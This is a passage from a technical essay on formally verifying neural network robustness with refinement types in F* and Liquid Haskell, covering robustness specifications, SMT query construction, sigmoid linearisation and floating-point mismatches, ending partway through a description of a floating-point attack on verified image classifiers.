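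### A robust neuron that is not an AND gate

The neuron that Komendantskaya and colleagues trained for the AND task in 2019, which wrongly outputs 1 on (1, 0), shows the difference. With its unrounded bias of −0.18375655 and weights of 0.19388244 and 0.19471828, the weighted sums for the four Boolean inputs are:

- (1, 1): −0.18375655 + 0.19388244 + 0.19471828 = 0.20484417
- (1, 0): −0.18375655 + 0.19388244 = 0.01012589
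- (0, 1): −0.18375655 + 0.19471828 = 0.01096173
- (0, 0): −0.18375655

Only the last is negative, so the neuron outputs 1 on the first three inputs and 0 on (0, 0). It computes OR.

Komendantskaya and colleagues stated robustness only for the output 1. In their F* version, they rounded the weights to 0.194 and 0.195 and subtracted a bias of 0.184. F* proved automatically that the neuron outputs 1 whenever both inputs are within 0.3 of 1. The neuron's errors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't contradict this proof, because those inputs lie outside that range.

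This OR neuron is more robust near (1, 1) than the correct AND neuron. Its weights total 0.38860072, so its largest safe ε is 0.20484417/0.38860072, or about 0.527, compared with 0.1 for the AND neuron. A neuron with zero weights and zero bias always outputs 1, so it has the type for every ε. A network can therefore be robust around one sample by giving the same answer everywhere, so the choice of samples matters as much as the size of the ball.

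This is easy to remedy by adding a type for (1, 0) that requires the output 0. The printed neuron violates this type even at ε = 0, and any solver would find the error immediately. Four samples cover every intended case for a Boolean gate with two inputs, but an image classifier has no such complete list.

### Inputs far from every sample

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that robustness proofs guarantee nothing about inputs that are not close to known ones, and a network in use is very likely to encounter such inputs. The balls around Fashion MNIST's 60,000 training images, which have 784 pixels each, fill very little of the input space. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each ball is a cube with sides of at most 0.2, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, and all 60,000 together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³.

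This number exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of the space consists of visual noise that a clothing classifier will never receive. It matters more whether the balls cover the images the classifier will receive, a set researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training data. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses balls around a test set for the same reason. Neither choice comes with a proof that the samples are representative, and a type checker cannot supply one.

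Another option is to drop the sample and compare all pairs of nearby inputs. Refinement types can express this because the predicate on one argument can mention an earlier argument:

same : x:ℝⁿ → x′:{x′ : ℝⁿ | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε} → {b : Bool | b = true}

same x x′ = (class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)))

A classifier that ever changes its answer violates this type, since there are always two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary and closer together than ε. For example, the AND neuron outputs 1 at (0.9, 0.9) and 0 at (0.9, 0.8999). *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) therefore uses a weaker property that applies only if the network is confident about x, because confidence is typically low near a boundary. For the AND neuron, the weighted sum can serve as the confidence. The weights total 1, so if the sum at x is at least ε, it is at least 0 at every x′ within ε, and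 the neuron outputs 1 at both points. The OR neuron also satisfies this property, because its weights total less than 1. Global robustness covers unseen inputs, but it only requires answers to be consistent, so they can still be wrong.

A property of pairs involves two runs of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes it as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a program. In F* or Liquid Haskell, the programmer calls the network twice. This was harder in VNN-LIB, the standard query format for neural network verifiers, because it could refer to only one network at a time. The drone study worked around a similar restriction by putting two copies of the network into one file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) added support for several networks and several applications of each. With either approach, the solver has to reason about two copies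 of the network.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A ball can also contain inputs that the network will never receive. If a pixel has its maximum value of 1, the ball with ε = 0.1 includes values up to 1.1. An extra condition in the precondition removes these:

{x : ℝⁿ | ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}

This type is a subtype of the original ball, so a network that is robust on the full ball is also robust on the smaller one. The extra condition can also make a false robustness claim true. For the AND neuron near (1, 0), the worst input in the full ball is (1 + ε, ε). If inputs cannot exceed 1, it becomes (1, ε), with a weighted sum of −0.4 + 0.5ε, and the safe range doubles from ε < 0.4 to ε < 0.8. Near (1, 1) the safe range does not change, because both coordinates of the worst input are already below 1.

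Other impossible inputs are harder to exclude. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that encodes "Yes" as 0 and "No" as 1. The condition x = 0 or x = 1 is exact, but each "or" can greatly increase the solver's work. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.005. A proof for this larger set still covers both valid values, but a counterexample at 0.005 does not show that the network fails on any valid input. Someone therefore has to check whether each counterexample could occur.

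This problem is worse for text. A language network receives each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that the ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. A proof of robustness would then cover only one meaningful input. The paper recommends hyper-rectangles, which are boxes whose width can differ in each dimension, so that a user can fit one around several related sentences. Such a box is no harder to write as a refinement type than an L∞ ball, since both use a pair of linear comparisons per dimension.

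The ball also leaves out changes that people would consider small. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a shape white, which is an L∞ distance of 1. The shifted image is therefore outside every ball with ε below 1, even though it looks almost identical.

### Balls in pixel space and in feature space

The precondition describes the numbers that enter the network, which may not be the quantities the user cares about. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap in *Vehicle*. Their example is a car controller that rescales positions between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.1 at the network's input is 0.8 metres on the road. The same gap appears in the 2020 talk, where the 784-number sample begins with 7.394 and −0.451. These cannot be pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ε of 0.01 in that type is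 not a change in brightness on that scale.

Converting ε is easy for simple rescaling but harder for the example models that come with StarChild, at least one of which uses principal component analysis (PCA), as its file name indicates. PCA replaces the 784 pixels of a Fashion MNIST image with 100 weighted sums, called features, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. The network has 100 inputs, so its robustness type describes a ball around these 100 features.

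Such a ball has a very different shape in pixel space. Many pixel changes leave all 100 features unchanged, because PCA discards the other 684 directions. The ball therefore extends as far in those directions as the pixel range allows, which helps the proof cover more images. In the directions that PCA keeps, small pixel changes can add up. With standard PCA and no further rescaling, changing every pixel by ε can move a feature by up to √784 × ε = 28ε. A guarantee for all pixel changes up to 0.1 may therefore require a feature ball of radius 2.8. A feature ball of radius 0.01 guarantees robustness only for pixel changes up to about 0.00036, less than a tenth of the smallest step in an image with 256 grey levels. This is a worst case, and the true figure depends on the weights that PCA computed.

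A programmer can avoid the conversion by including PCA in the verified function as an additional first layer. This needs no new kind of arithmetic because PCA only computes weighted sums, and the precondition is then a ball in pixel space. But the extra layer adds 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights to a network that, with 64 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, has only 7,114 constants. The total of 85,514 is close to the 101,770 constants of the digit classifier that Komendantskaya and colleagues considered too large for any SMT solver.

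## How a typed network becomes a solver query

The AND neuron's type in F* requires run model [a; b] to equal [1] for every a and b between 0.9 and 1.1. An SMT solver has built-in rules for adding and comparing numbers, but none for user-defined functions such as run. The type checker therefore has to supply the definitions of run and every function it calls before the solver can prove anything about the neuron.

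Translating a network into a solver query is easier in a functional language. As Komendantskaya and colleagues noted in their 2020 talk, a pure function in F* or Liquid Haskell always returns the same result for the same arguments, so its definition can serve directly as a logical equation. A Python function can change a variable or read a file, and then no such equation holds.

The harder question is how often to use the equation. Replacing a call with the function's definition is called unfolding, and a function that calls itself can be unfolded without end. In a network, this matters most for the weighted sum. If the library stores weights and inputs as lists, it would typically compute the sum with a function like this one:

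```
dot []       []       = 0
dot (w : ws) (x : xs) = w * x + dot ws xs
```

The colon separates the first element of a list from the rest. The function multiplies the first weight by the first input, then calls itself on the remaining weights and inputs.

### Reflection in Liquid Haskell

*Refinement Reflection* (Vazou, Tondwalkar et al., 2017) introduced the method Liquid Haskell uses to copy a function's definition into its result type. The programmer marks dot with the word "reflect", and Liquid Haskell creates a logical function of the same name. At first, this function is uninterpreted, so the solver's constraints allow dot [0.5, 0.5] [a, b] to be −1000, and no robustness proof could succeed.

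Liquid Haskell then strengthens the result type of dot, so that the result must equal whatever the definition gives. Each call in the program now adds one equation to the solver's assumptions, with the actual arguments filled in:

dot [0.5, 0.5] [a, b] = 0.5a + dot [0.5] [b]

Each call in a proof unfolds the function's definition only once, so the shorter recursive call on the right-hand side of the equation needs its own unfolding. In the Fibonacci example from Vazou and colleagues, a programmer proving that fib 2 is 1 has to mention fib 0, fib 1 and fib 2 somewhere in the proof so that the solver receives all three equations.

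Liquid Haskell reflects a function only after checking that it terminates and covers every permitted input. Without the termination check, a function that calls itself forever could pass as a proof that every integer equals 0, and the solver could use this false result in other proofs.

Listing the calls by hand soon becomes tedious, so the same paper adds a search procedure called Proof by Logical Evaluation (PLE). It splits each definition into cases, each with a condition, or guard, such as "both lists are empty". For every call in the verification condition, PLE uses the solver to check whether one of the guards must be true. If so, it adds the equation for that case. It repeats this until the solver can prove the goal or there is nothing left to unfold. For the AND neuron, it needs three unfoldings of dot:

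dot [0.5, 0.5] [a, b] = 0.5a + dot [0.5] [b]

dot [0.5] [b] = 0.5b + dot [] []

dot [] [] = 0

Together they reduce the call to 0.5a + 0.5b. Vazou and colleagues proved that PLE finds a proof whenever unfolding definitions is enough, and that it always stops under conditions that programs usually meet. PLE cannot produce a proof by induction on its own. If a network had an unknown number of inputs, PLE could not determine whether the list is empty, so it would stop and the programmer would have to write the induction. This problem doesn't arise for a trained network because its size is fixed.

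PLE also unfolds a function only when it is applied to all its arguments. If a programmer defines a network as "layer 1 followed by layer 2", without mentioning an input, PLE has nothing to unfold. *PLEX* (Ferrarini, Vazou and Swierstra, 2026) removes this restriction. It can replace a function f with "the function that takes x and returns f(x)", which supplies the missing argument. It can also apply such an unnamed function to an argument, and use equalities between functions that it finds while checking the cases of a definition.

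With PLEX, Liquid Haskell verified eight programs that PLE could not handle, including a compiler for a small arithmetic language but no neural networks. The eight needed only 27 lines of explicit proof and took about 23 seconds in total, and PLEX slowed Liquid Haskell's existing test suite by 5%. PLE may often be enough for robustness types, because they always apply the network to an input. PLEX would help more with claims about networks as whole functions, for example that a simplified network is identical to the original. But PLEX doesn't make large weighted sums any easier, because the same solver still has to do the arithmetic.

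### Equations and fuel in F*

F* leaves more of the unfolding to Z3. It sends each function's definition as an equation that holds for all arguments, together with a pattern. According to the F* chapter on Z3, Z3 uses an equation only when a term matching its pattern appears during the search. For dot, the pattern would be any call to dot. Since each unfolding of a recursive function produces another matching call, Z3 could keep unfolding it forever.

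F* prevents this with a counter called fuel. Each unfolding uses one unit, and Z3 has to stop unfolding when none are left. F* starts with a small amount and, if the query fails, retries with more, up to a limit the user can set. In the chapter's example, F* has to prove that the factorial of 3 is 6. The attempts with 0 and 2 units failed after 31 and 47 milliseconds, and the attempt with 4 units succeeded in 48. Four is the minimum because Z3 has to unfold the function at 3, 2, 1 and 0.

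By the same count, dot needs 3 units of fuel for the AND neuron and 785 for a neuron with 784 inputs. The chapter recommends rethinking any slow proof that needs more than 2 units, because the limit applies to all recursive functions at once and a high limit greatly enlarges the search. It can also be hard to tell how much fuel a true claim needs. In an example from Vazou and colleagues, the function pos returns 0 for negative n and 1 + pos(n − 1) otherwise. F* needs at least 3 units of fuel to prove that pos(n) = 3 + pos(n − 3) for n above 5, whereas PLE proves it without a fuel setting.

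Normalisation removes the need for fuel. F*'s *Under the hood* mentions two normalisation engines, which simplify an expression by running the program as far as possible. Even when a and b are unknown, the engines can replace run and dot with their definitions. This leaves only arithmetic on a and b, so Z3 has no recursive calls to unfold.

Activation functions need separate treatment because a network library passes them as values, which Z3's logic doesn't allow. *From F* to SMT* (2016) describes how F* handles them by adding a logical function that represents applying one value to another.

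### The AND neuron's query

For the AND neuron, the subtyping rule gives this verification condition:

for all real a and b, if 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 1.1 and 0.9 ≤ b ≤ 1.1, then run model [a; b] = [1]

Unfolding turns the left side of the last equation into arithmetic:

run model [a; b]

= [threshold(−0.9 + dot [0.5, 0.5] [a, b])]

= [threshold(−0.9 + 0.5a + 0.5b)]

= [if −0.9 + 0.5a + 0.5b ≥ 0 then 1 else 0]

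The negation keeps the precondition and denies the postcondition. Without the surrounding definitions, it looks like this in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers:

```
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const b Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.9 a) (<= a 1.1)))
(assert (and (<= 0.9 b) (<= b 1.1)))
(assert (not (= 1.0
  (ite (>= (+ (* 0.5 a) (* 0.5 b) (- 0.9)) 0.0) 1.0 0.0))))
(check-sat)
```

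In SMT-LIB, operators come before their arguments, and ite means "if, then, else". Its "assert" adds an assumption, whereas "assert" in F* states something to prove.

The "ite" has two possible outcomes. If the weighted sum is at least 0, its value is 1, and the last assumption would require 1 to differ from 1. If the sum is negative, the value is 0 and the last assumption holds. A counterexample would therefore have to satisfy these three conditions:

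a ≥ 0.9

b ≥ 0.9

0.5a + 0.5b < 0.9

Halving the first two conditions gives 0.5a ≥ 0.45 and 0.5b ≥ 0.45. Adding these gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≥ 0.9, which contradicts the third condition. The solver returns "unsat", so the neuron has its declared type. The proof doesn't use the upper limits of 1.1.

The multipliers 0.5 and 0.5 are a complete proof that anyone can check by hand. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory set of linear inequalities has such multipliers, and solvers can find them efficiently. Z3 does this with a version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear optimisation. With ε = 0.11, where the type is false, the same addition gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≥ 0.89, which is not a contradiction.

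### Why the weights have to be numbers

The query is linear because 0.5 is a constant. If the weights were variables, the sum would contain the products w₁a and w₂b, which linear real arithmetic does not allow.

A reasonable claim can produce such a query, for example that every neuron with weights of at least 0.45 and a bias of at least −0.81 outputs 1 on this range. The claim is true because the smallest possible weighted sum is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. But adding up multiples of the assumptions no longer proves it. The proof has to multiply the inequality w₁ ≥ 0.45 by the variable a, which a solver for linear arithmetic cannot do. Z3 has a separate method for products of variables, but Komendantskaya and colleagues describe solvers as slower and less reliable on this kind of arithmetic. The F* chapter suggests that new projects consider switching that method off and proving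 the necessary steps with lemmas.

A query about one trained network can have the same problem if Z3 stops unfolding definitions too early. Until Z3 unfolds the definition of model, "the first weight of model" is an unknown, and multiplying it by a gives a product of two unknowns. After unfolding, the product is 0.5a. Likewise, in the factorial example, n × factorial(n − 1) becomes a multiplication by a constant only once Z3 has derived that n is 3.

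### The same neuron in Python, Coq and F*

The 2019 paper by Komendantskaya and colleagues compares three ways to verify an AND neuron: a Python experiment on a grid of test points, F*, and the proof assistant Coq.

| Language | Inputs in the claim | Result | Manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with Z3 | A grid of points | Tests only | A proof that the grid is adequate |
| Coq | Exactly (1, 1) | No proof | The whole proof |
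| F* | All inputs within 0.3 of (1, 1) | Automatic proof | None beyond the claim |

The paper argues that the Python method cannot, even in principle, prove properties of the network directly. That is true of the method they used, but Python's interface to Z3 doesn't force anyone to use a grid. A programmer could read the trained weights from the Python object and give Z3 the weighted sum. For the rounded weights in the F* version, the query would be:

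a ≥ 0.7, b ≥ 0.7 and 0.194a + 0.195b − 0.184 < 0

The multipliers 0.194 and 0.195 refute it as before, for every real input in the range and without a pen-and-paper proof.

The remaining weakness is that the programmer has written the neuron twice, once to run it and once for Z3, and the two versions can differ. Cordeiro and colleagues see this as a general problem in neural network verification and argue that people should ideally verify the program itself rather than an idealised description of it. F* needs no second version because the assertion refers to the same neuron that the program runs.

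However, the network usually still comes from Python. *StarChild* includes a script that converts models from Keras, a Python machine learning library, into F* files. A proof in F* applies to the converted network, so anyone who runs the Python original also relies on the script being correct.

Komendantskaya and colleagues represented the neuron in Coq using fractions, since real numbers are harder to work with there. They easily proved that any neuron whose earlier outputs were all 0 or 1 will next output 0 or 1. But they could not prove that their particular neuron outputs 1 on the input (1, 1). When they tried to compute the output, Coq printed a few hundred lines of unevaluated code. They concluded that interactive provers are largely unusable for checking the robustness of individual networks.

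The cause appears narrower from the printed code. It defines the neuron as a lemma ending in Qed, which makes Coq hide the contents from later computation. The output is stuck where Coq would need to read the neuron's bias. Ending the definition with Defined instead would keep the contents visible. The two weights of 0.2 would then add up to 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the output would be 1. Coq's lra tactic proves linear inequalities automatically, so Coq could probably also prove a claim about a whole range of inputs.

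The comparison therefore gives weaker evidence for refinement types than the table suggests. All three languages can handle one neuron. The types automate the step from the program to the formula, but the solver has to do the same arithmetic as it would for a query written by hand.

### The size of the query for a digit classifier

The figure of at least 1,280 occurrences of each input, which Komendantskaya and colleagues gave for the digit classifier, is its 128 hidden neurons times its 10 outputs. A smaller network shows why the two numbers are multiplied:

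h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂

y₂ = h₁ − h₂

Substituting the definitions of h₁ and h₂ into the outputs gives:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

Each output now contains its own copy of both hidden neurons, so x₁ occurs 2 × 2 = 4 times. In the first version it occurs twice, once per hidden neuron.

For the digit classifier, substitution puts a copy of all 128 hidden neurons into each of the 10 outputs. Each copied neuron contains every input once, so each input occurs at least 1,280 times. Substitution also copies the hidden layer's constants ten times, so the formula contains (784 × 128 + 128) × 10 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 1,006,090 constants instead of 101,770. Writing ReLU(z) as "if z > 0 then z else 0" uses z twice, which raises the occurrences of each input to 2,560.

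If the query instead has a variable for the value of each neuron, as in the first version of the small network, each input occurs 128 times and each constant once. The query needs 1,050 variables: 784 for the inputs, 128 for the weighted sums in the hidden layer, 128 for the results of ReLU and 10 for the outputs. The extra variables don't change the answer, because the inputs determine their values.

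The difference grows quickly with depth. With L hidden layers of 128 neurons, substitution produces 10 × 128^L occurrences of each input, because each hidden layer multiplies that number by 128.

| Hidden layers | Occurrences of each input after substitution | Occurrences with named neurons | Constants with named neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 128 | 101,770 |
| 2 | 163,840 | 128 | 118,282 |
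| 3 | 20,971,520 | 128 | 134,794 |
| 4 | 2,684,354,560 | 128 | 151,306 |

With named neurons, each extra layer adds only its own 16,512 constants. The exponential growth in the second column therefore comes from how the formula is written and can be avoided.

Liquid Haskell's PLE adds separate equations, and F* sends the definitions and lets Z3 unfold them, so neither tool necessarily produces the fully substituted formula. Z3 also stores identical subexpressions only once. Full normalisation is riskier because replacing every name with its definition can create repeated copies of a subexpression. The count of 1,280 occurrences therefore applies to one possible encoding, and Komendantskaya and colleagues did not report measuring a query that either tool generated.

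### Where the time goes

A check can be slow even when the formula is compact, because functions must be unfolded before the arithmetic begins. With the list version of dot, a neuron with n inputs needs n + 1 unfoldings. For the whole digit classifier, the total is 785 × 128 + 129 × 10 = 101,770, which equals the number of constants because each neuron has n weights and one bias. PLE also has to decide whether each unfolding's guard holds.

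By default, F* adds to the solver's work by wrapping every integer in a "box" and treating addition and multiplication as functions with their own equations. If it treats real numbers in the same way, the classifier's 101,632 multiplications and as many additions require more than 200,000 uses of such equations. According to the F* chapter, a typical query needs a few thousand. The chapter also describes options that remove most of the boxes for integers, but no setting is best for every proof.

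An experiment in the chapter shows that unfolding can use up the available time even when the arithmetic is trivial. It adds one true but irrelevant assumption to the proof that the factorial of 3 is 6, namely that for every number x some factorial is larger than x. Each use creates a new number to which Z3 can apply the assumption again. The proof, which had taken milliseconds, failed after 5.6 seconds and 57,046 uses of quantified formulas. With twice the resource limit, it failed after 14 seconds, then succeeded when F* retried the same query.

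The length of a query adds work of its own, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. Even for a tiny module, F* sends Z3 about 150,000 lines of background definitions and comments. Z3 still solved the original factorial query in 48 milliseconds, because the patterns leave most of these definitions unused. Extra length matters more when the solver has to process the added terms, such as copies of hidden neurons. *Amethyst*, a library for Agda, follows the same principles as StarChild and Lazuli but generates "far more concise SMT queries", according to its documentation. This suggests that the translation caused part of the problem in 2020, though the claim is about query size, not time saved.

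Finally, the solver's search takes time. According to a draft guide to the internals of Z3, its default engine combines a search over true-or-false choices with solvers for particular theories, such as arithmetic. The AND neuron's query contains one such choice, whether the weighted sum reaches 0. The digit classifier's query has up to 128, one for the phase of each hidden ReLU. Fixing all of these choices leaves a linear problem with about 100,000 coefficients, which is a routine size for linear optimisation software. Z3 is slower because it calculates with exact fractions. The possible combinations of phases are therefore a stronger reason than the number of constants alone to expect that the classifier would overwhelm every solver.

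These sources of delay can be measured separately. F* can save its query to a file, and running Z3 on that file alone excludes the time F* spends on type checking. A hand-written query for the same network, with concrete weights and a variable for each neuron, also excludes the effects of unfolding and boxing. If Z3 is still slow on that query, a better translation from types to formulas is unlikely to help much.

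## Non-linear activations and rounding: which network the proof is about

The queries so far needed only weighted sums and comparisons. The exponentials in sigmoid and softmax produce curves, which no formula of linear real arithmetic can describe exactly. To verify a network with such curves, a programmer needs to either use a solver for a richer arithmetic or replace the curves with simpler functions. Replacing the curves makes the proof about a different network from the trained one. Rounding and file conversion can cause the same mismatch even in a ReLU network.

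### What solvers offer beyond linear arithmetic

Z3 can also handle polynomials, in which variables multiply one another. According to Komendantskaya and colleagues, its procedure builds on cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This method divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Testing one point per cell is then enough to decide the formula. For the conditions x² < 2 and x > 1, signs can change only at −√2, 1 and √2. These three points and the four intervals around them make seven cells, and x = 1.2, in the cell between 1 and √2, satisfies both conditions.

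With more variables, the method eliminates them one at a time, and each elimination can produce many new polynomials. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Z3 avoids building all the cells by trying values for the variables in turn. When it gets stuck, it computes only the cell around the failed attempt and excludes it. This often saves a lot of work, but the worst case is still doubly exponential.

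The method cannot handle exponentials because it has to find the exact points where polynomials equal zero, and e^z is not a polynomial. Tarski proved that polynomial problems over the real numbers are decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that adding the exponential function keeps them decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. In their slides, Komendantskaya and colleagues list "undecidable verification for non-linear functions" among the main obstacles, which is too strong for polynomials. For networks, running time is the more immediate obstacle.

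In 2020, Komendantskaya and colleagues knew of only one solver, MetiTarski, with built-in support for exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. It bounds each of these functions above and below by polynomials, or ratios of polynomials, and passes the result to a solver for polynomials, so it is slow wherever that solver is slow. They quote its documentation's warning that there is "very little hope" of a proof with more than four or five continuous variables. An AND gate, with two inputs, is within that limit, but the digit classifier has 784 inputs.

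One alternative to MetiTarski is cvc5, which accepts exponentials but may return "unknown". Another is dReal, which returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat". "Delta-sat" means that the formula is satisfiable if one allows a small error chosen by the user. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022) compares several encodings of the sigmoid for iSAT, another non-linear solver, and uses iSAT to check safety properties. StarChild could not use any of these solvers without a new translation, because F* relies on Z3.

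If only the last layer uses softmax, a proof of classification robustness can leave out the exponentials and compare the weighted sums directly. Softmax divides every e^(zᵢ) by the same sum, and e^z always rises with z, so the largest score before softmax is also the largest after it. The shortcut doesn't work when the type limits the scores themselves, as the digit classifier's type does, or when hidden layers contain sigmoids whose outputs go into further sums.

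### StarChild's sigmoid neuron

The AND neuron in *StarChild*'s README has two weights of 228300/13 (about 17,561.5), a bias of −337910/13 (about −25,993.1) and the activation function "Sigmoid". The README asserts that it outputs exactly 1 or exactly 0 on all four Boolean inputs, and also everywhere within 0.24 of them. At (1.24, 0.24), which is in the ball around (1, 0), the weighted sum is

228300/13 × 1.48 − 337910/13 = (337884 − 337910)/13 = −2

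The sigmoid of −2 is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.119, but the claim requires 0.

| Sample | Worst input in the ball | Weighted sum | True sigmoid | Claimed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.76, 0.76) | 700.5 | 1 minus about 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1.24, 0.24) | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.24, 1.24) | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0.24, 0.24) | −17,563.5 | about 10⁻⁷⁶²⁸ | 0 |

All eight of the README's claims are false for the true sigmoid, including the four without an epsilon, because 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is never exactly 0 or 1. The README lists them as proved, so the theorem must be about a different function. Komendantskaya and colleagues recommend linearisation in their slides ("Linearise effectively!"), and the library evidently linearises the sigmoid.

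The README doesn't define the straight pieces, but its numbers give a strong hint. The simplest candidate is the sigmoid's tangent at z = 0, cut off at 0 and 1:

s(z) = 0 if z ≤ −2

s(z) = z/4 + 1/2 if −2 < z < 2

s(z) = 1 if z ≥ 2

With the clipped tangent, the claim near (1, 0) requires a weighted sum z of at most −2 at (1 + ε, ε), which is true exactly when ε ≤ 0.24. The README's epsilon matches this limit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A line with slope 0.2 through the same midpoint would give 0.1 at z = −2, making the claim false. The clipped tangent is therefore the likely substitute, though other functions that reach 0 by z = −2 would also satisfy the claims.

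### From the substitute back to the original

A proof about the substitute also constrains the original network if we know the maximum difference between them. The clipped tangent differs most from the sigmoid at z = −2 and z = 2, by about 0.119. The sigmoid neuron therefore outputs less than 0.12 wherever F* proves that the substitute outputs 0, and more than 0.88 wherever F* proves that it outputs 1. If a program treats every output above 0.5 as "true", the sigmoid gate works throughout the four balls.

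The same reasoning applies to a whole network f and its substitute g. Suppose each output of g is within η of the corresponding output of f for every input in the ball. If the outputs of g stay within δ of their values at the sample, the outputs of f stay within δ + 2η of theirs. If the top score of g always leads by more than 2η, f predicts the same class as g. But a proof that an output of g is exactly 0 shows only that the corresponding output of f is within η of 0.

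A small η is hard to find for a network with hidden layers. Suppose 64 sigmoid neurons feed into another sigmoid neuron through weights of 0.5. Each of them can be off by 0.119, so the next weighted sum can be off by 64 × 0.5 × 0.119, or about 3.8. That could move the sum from −1.9 to 1.9 and the sigmoid from 0.13 to 0.87, so this limit is nearly useless. A proof can't assume that the errors partly cancel, although in practice they would. Using twelve pieces of width 1 between −6 and 6, with a flat piece at each end, reduces the sigmoid's largest approximation error to about 0.012. However, each neuron then has 14 pieces instead of 3, and the solver may have to check many combinations of them.

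Verifiers for larger networks usually enclose the curve between two straight lines instead of replacing it with one function:

αₗz + βₗ ≤ σ(z) ≤ αᵤz + βᵤ

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the lines need to bound it only over the range of z that can occur. The solver may pick any output between them. Every output of the original network remains possible, so "unsat" proves the claim for the original, and there is no need to calculate η.

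Which lines are valid bounds depends on the range of z. The chord between the two endpoints lies above the sigmoid when z is negative throughout the range, because the sigmoid curves upwards there, and below it when z is positive throughout. If the range includes 0, the chord can cross the curve and then bounds it on neither side. LeanCert's *Verified DeepPoly Sigmoid Relaxation*, a module for the proof assistant Lean, builds its bounds from this chord and from the simpler fact that the sigmoid always increases. That fact alone is enough for StarChild's neuron. Near (1, 0), the weighted sum never exceeds −2, so the output never exceeds 0.12.

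Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, bound the sigmoid with tangent lines whose slopes can be adjusted. A line with slope α touches the sigmoid where the curve's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), equals α, and this determines the line's intercept. The slope can be at most 1/4, and the range of z limits it further. Within these limits, the verifier can adjust every slope step by step to improve the final bound, which remains valid at each step.

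They tested the method on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 83 seconds for α-CROWN, the bounding method of a leading specialised verifier. In the experiment that varied the spread of the weights, its bounds were also slightly tighter than α-CROWN's for all five networks of this size, but α-CROWN's were clearly better for most networks with 5 neurons per layer. Four thousand sigmoids are far more than MetiTarski could handle. However, both methods compute only a bound, and a bound that is too loose leaves the query undecided.

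A solver that works with the enclosing lines can also return a false alarm, an input that satisfies the lines but not the curve. For a ReLU, the natural fix is to treat the two phases separately, since the function is exactly linear in each. A sigmoid has no linear phases, so a gap remains between the lines and the curve on any piece, however short. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that cutting the curve too finely can produce more cases than current verifiers can handle. It instead uses each false alarm to decide where to tighten the lines.

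Komendantskaya and colleagues prefer to change the network. People rarely care which network they use as long as it is accurate, so they can linearise the activation functions during or after training, then verify and deploy the linearised network. This is the cleanest solution, because the proof then concerns the deployed network and η no longer matters. It does require testing the accuracy again and making sure that nobody deploys the original by mistake, which could easily happen when the F* file still describes the activation as "Sigmoid".

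### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a linearised network differs from the program that runs it. The proof uses real numbers, whereas most neural networks run in single-precision floating point. This format keeps 24 binary digits, about seven decimal ones, and rounds after every operation. It can't represent 228300/13 exactly. The nearest available weight is 17561.5390625, and the nearest bias is −25993.076171875. At (1.24, 0.24), exact arithmetic with these constants gives

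17561.5390625 × 1.48 − 25993.076171875 = −1.998359375

The clipped tangent then outputs about 0.0004, so storing the constants is enough to make StarChild's claim false. Lazuli's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, rounds the same constants to 17561.5 and −25993.1, which happens to be safe because the sum becomes −2.08.

Rounding can also make a false claim true. Lazuli's example uses an epsilon of 0.1, so the worst weighted sum near (1, 0) is −4919.3. The true sigmoid of that sum is about 10⁻²¹³⁶, far below the smallest positive number in single or double precision, so a program that computes the sigmoid outputs exactly 0, as Lazuli's type requires.

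The same mismatch caused the crash in the 2019 Python experiment by Komendantskaya and colleagues. Python calculates the grid point 0.1 × 9.5 as 0.9500000000000001, and Z3 keeps every digit. When the program requested only ten decimal places, Z3 returned "0.9500000000?", with a question mark for the missing digits, and Python could not convert this text to a number.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that had been trained to be robust on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used MIPVerify, a verifier designed to return either a proof or a counterexample, and five ways in which the PyTorch framework can compute a convolution. Their search had three steps:

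1. Darken an image until the verifier only just accepts it as robust. A brightness factor lower by about 10⁻⁷ would already make the verifier reject it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball that comes closest to a wrong class.
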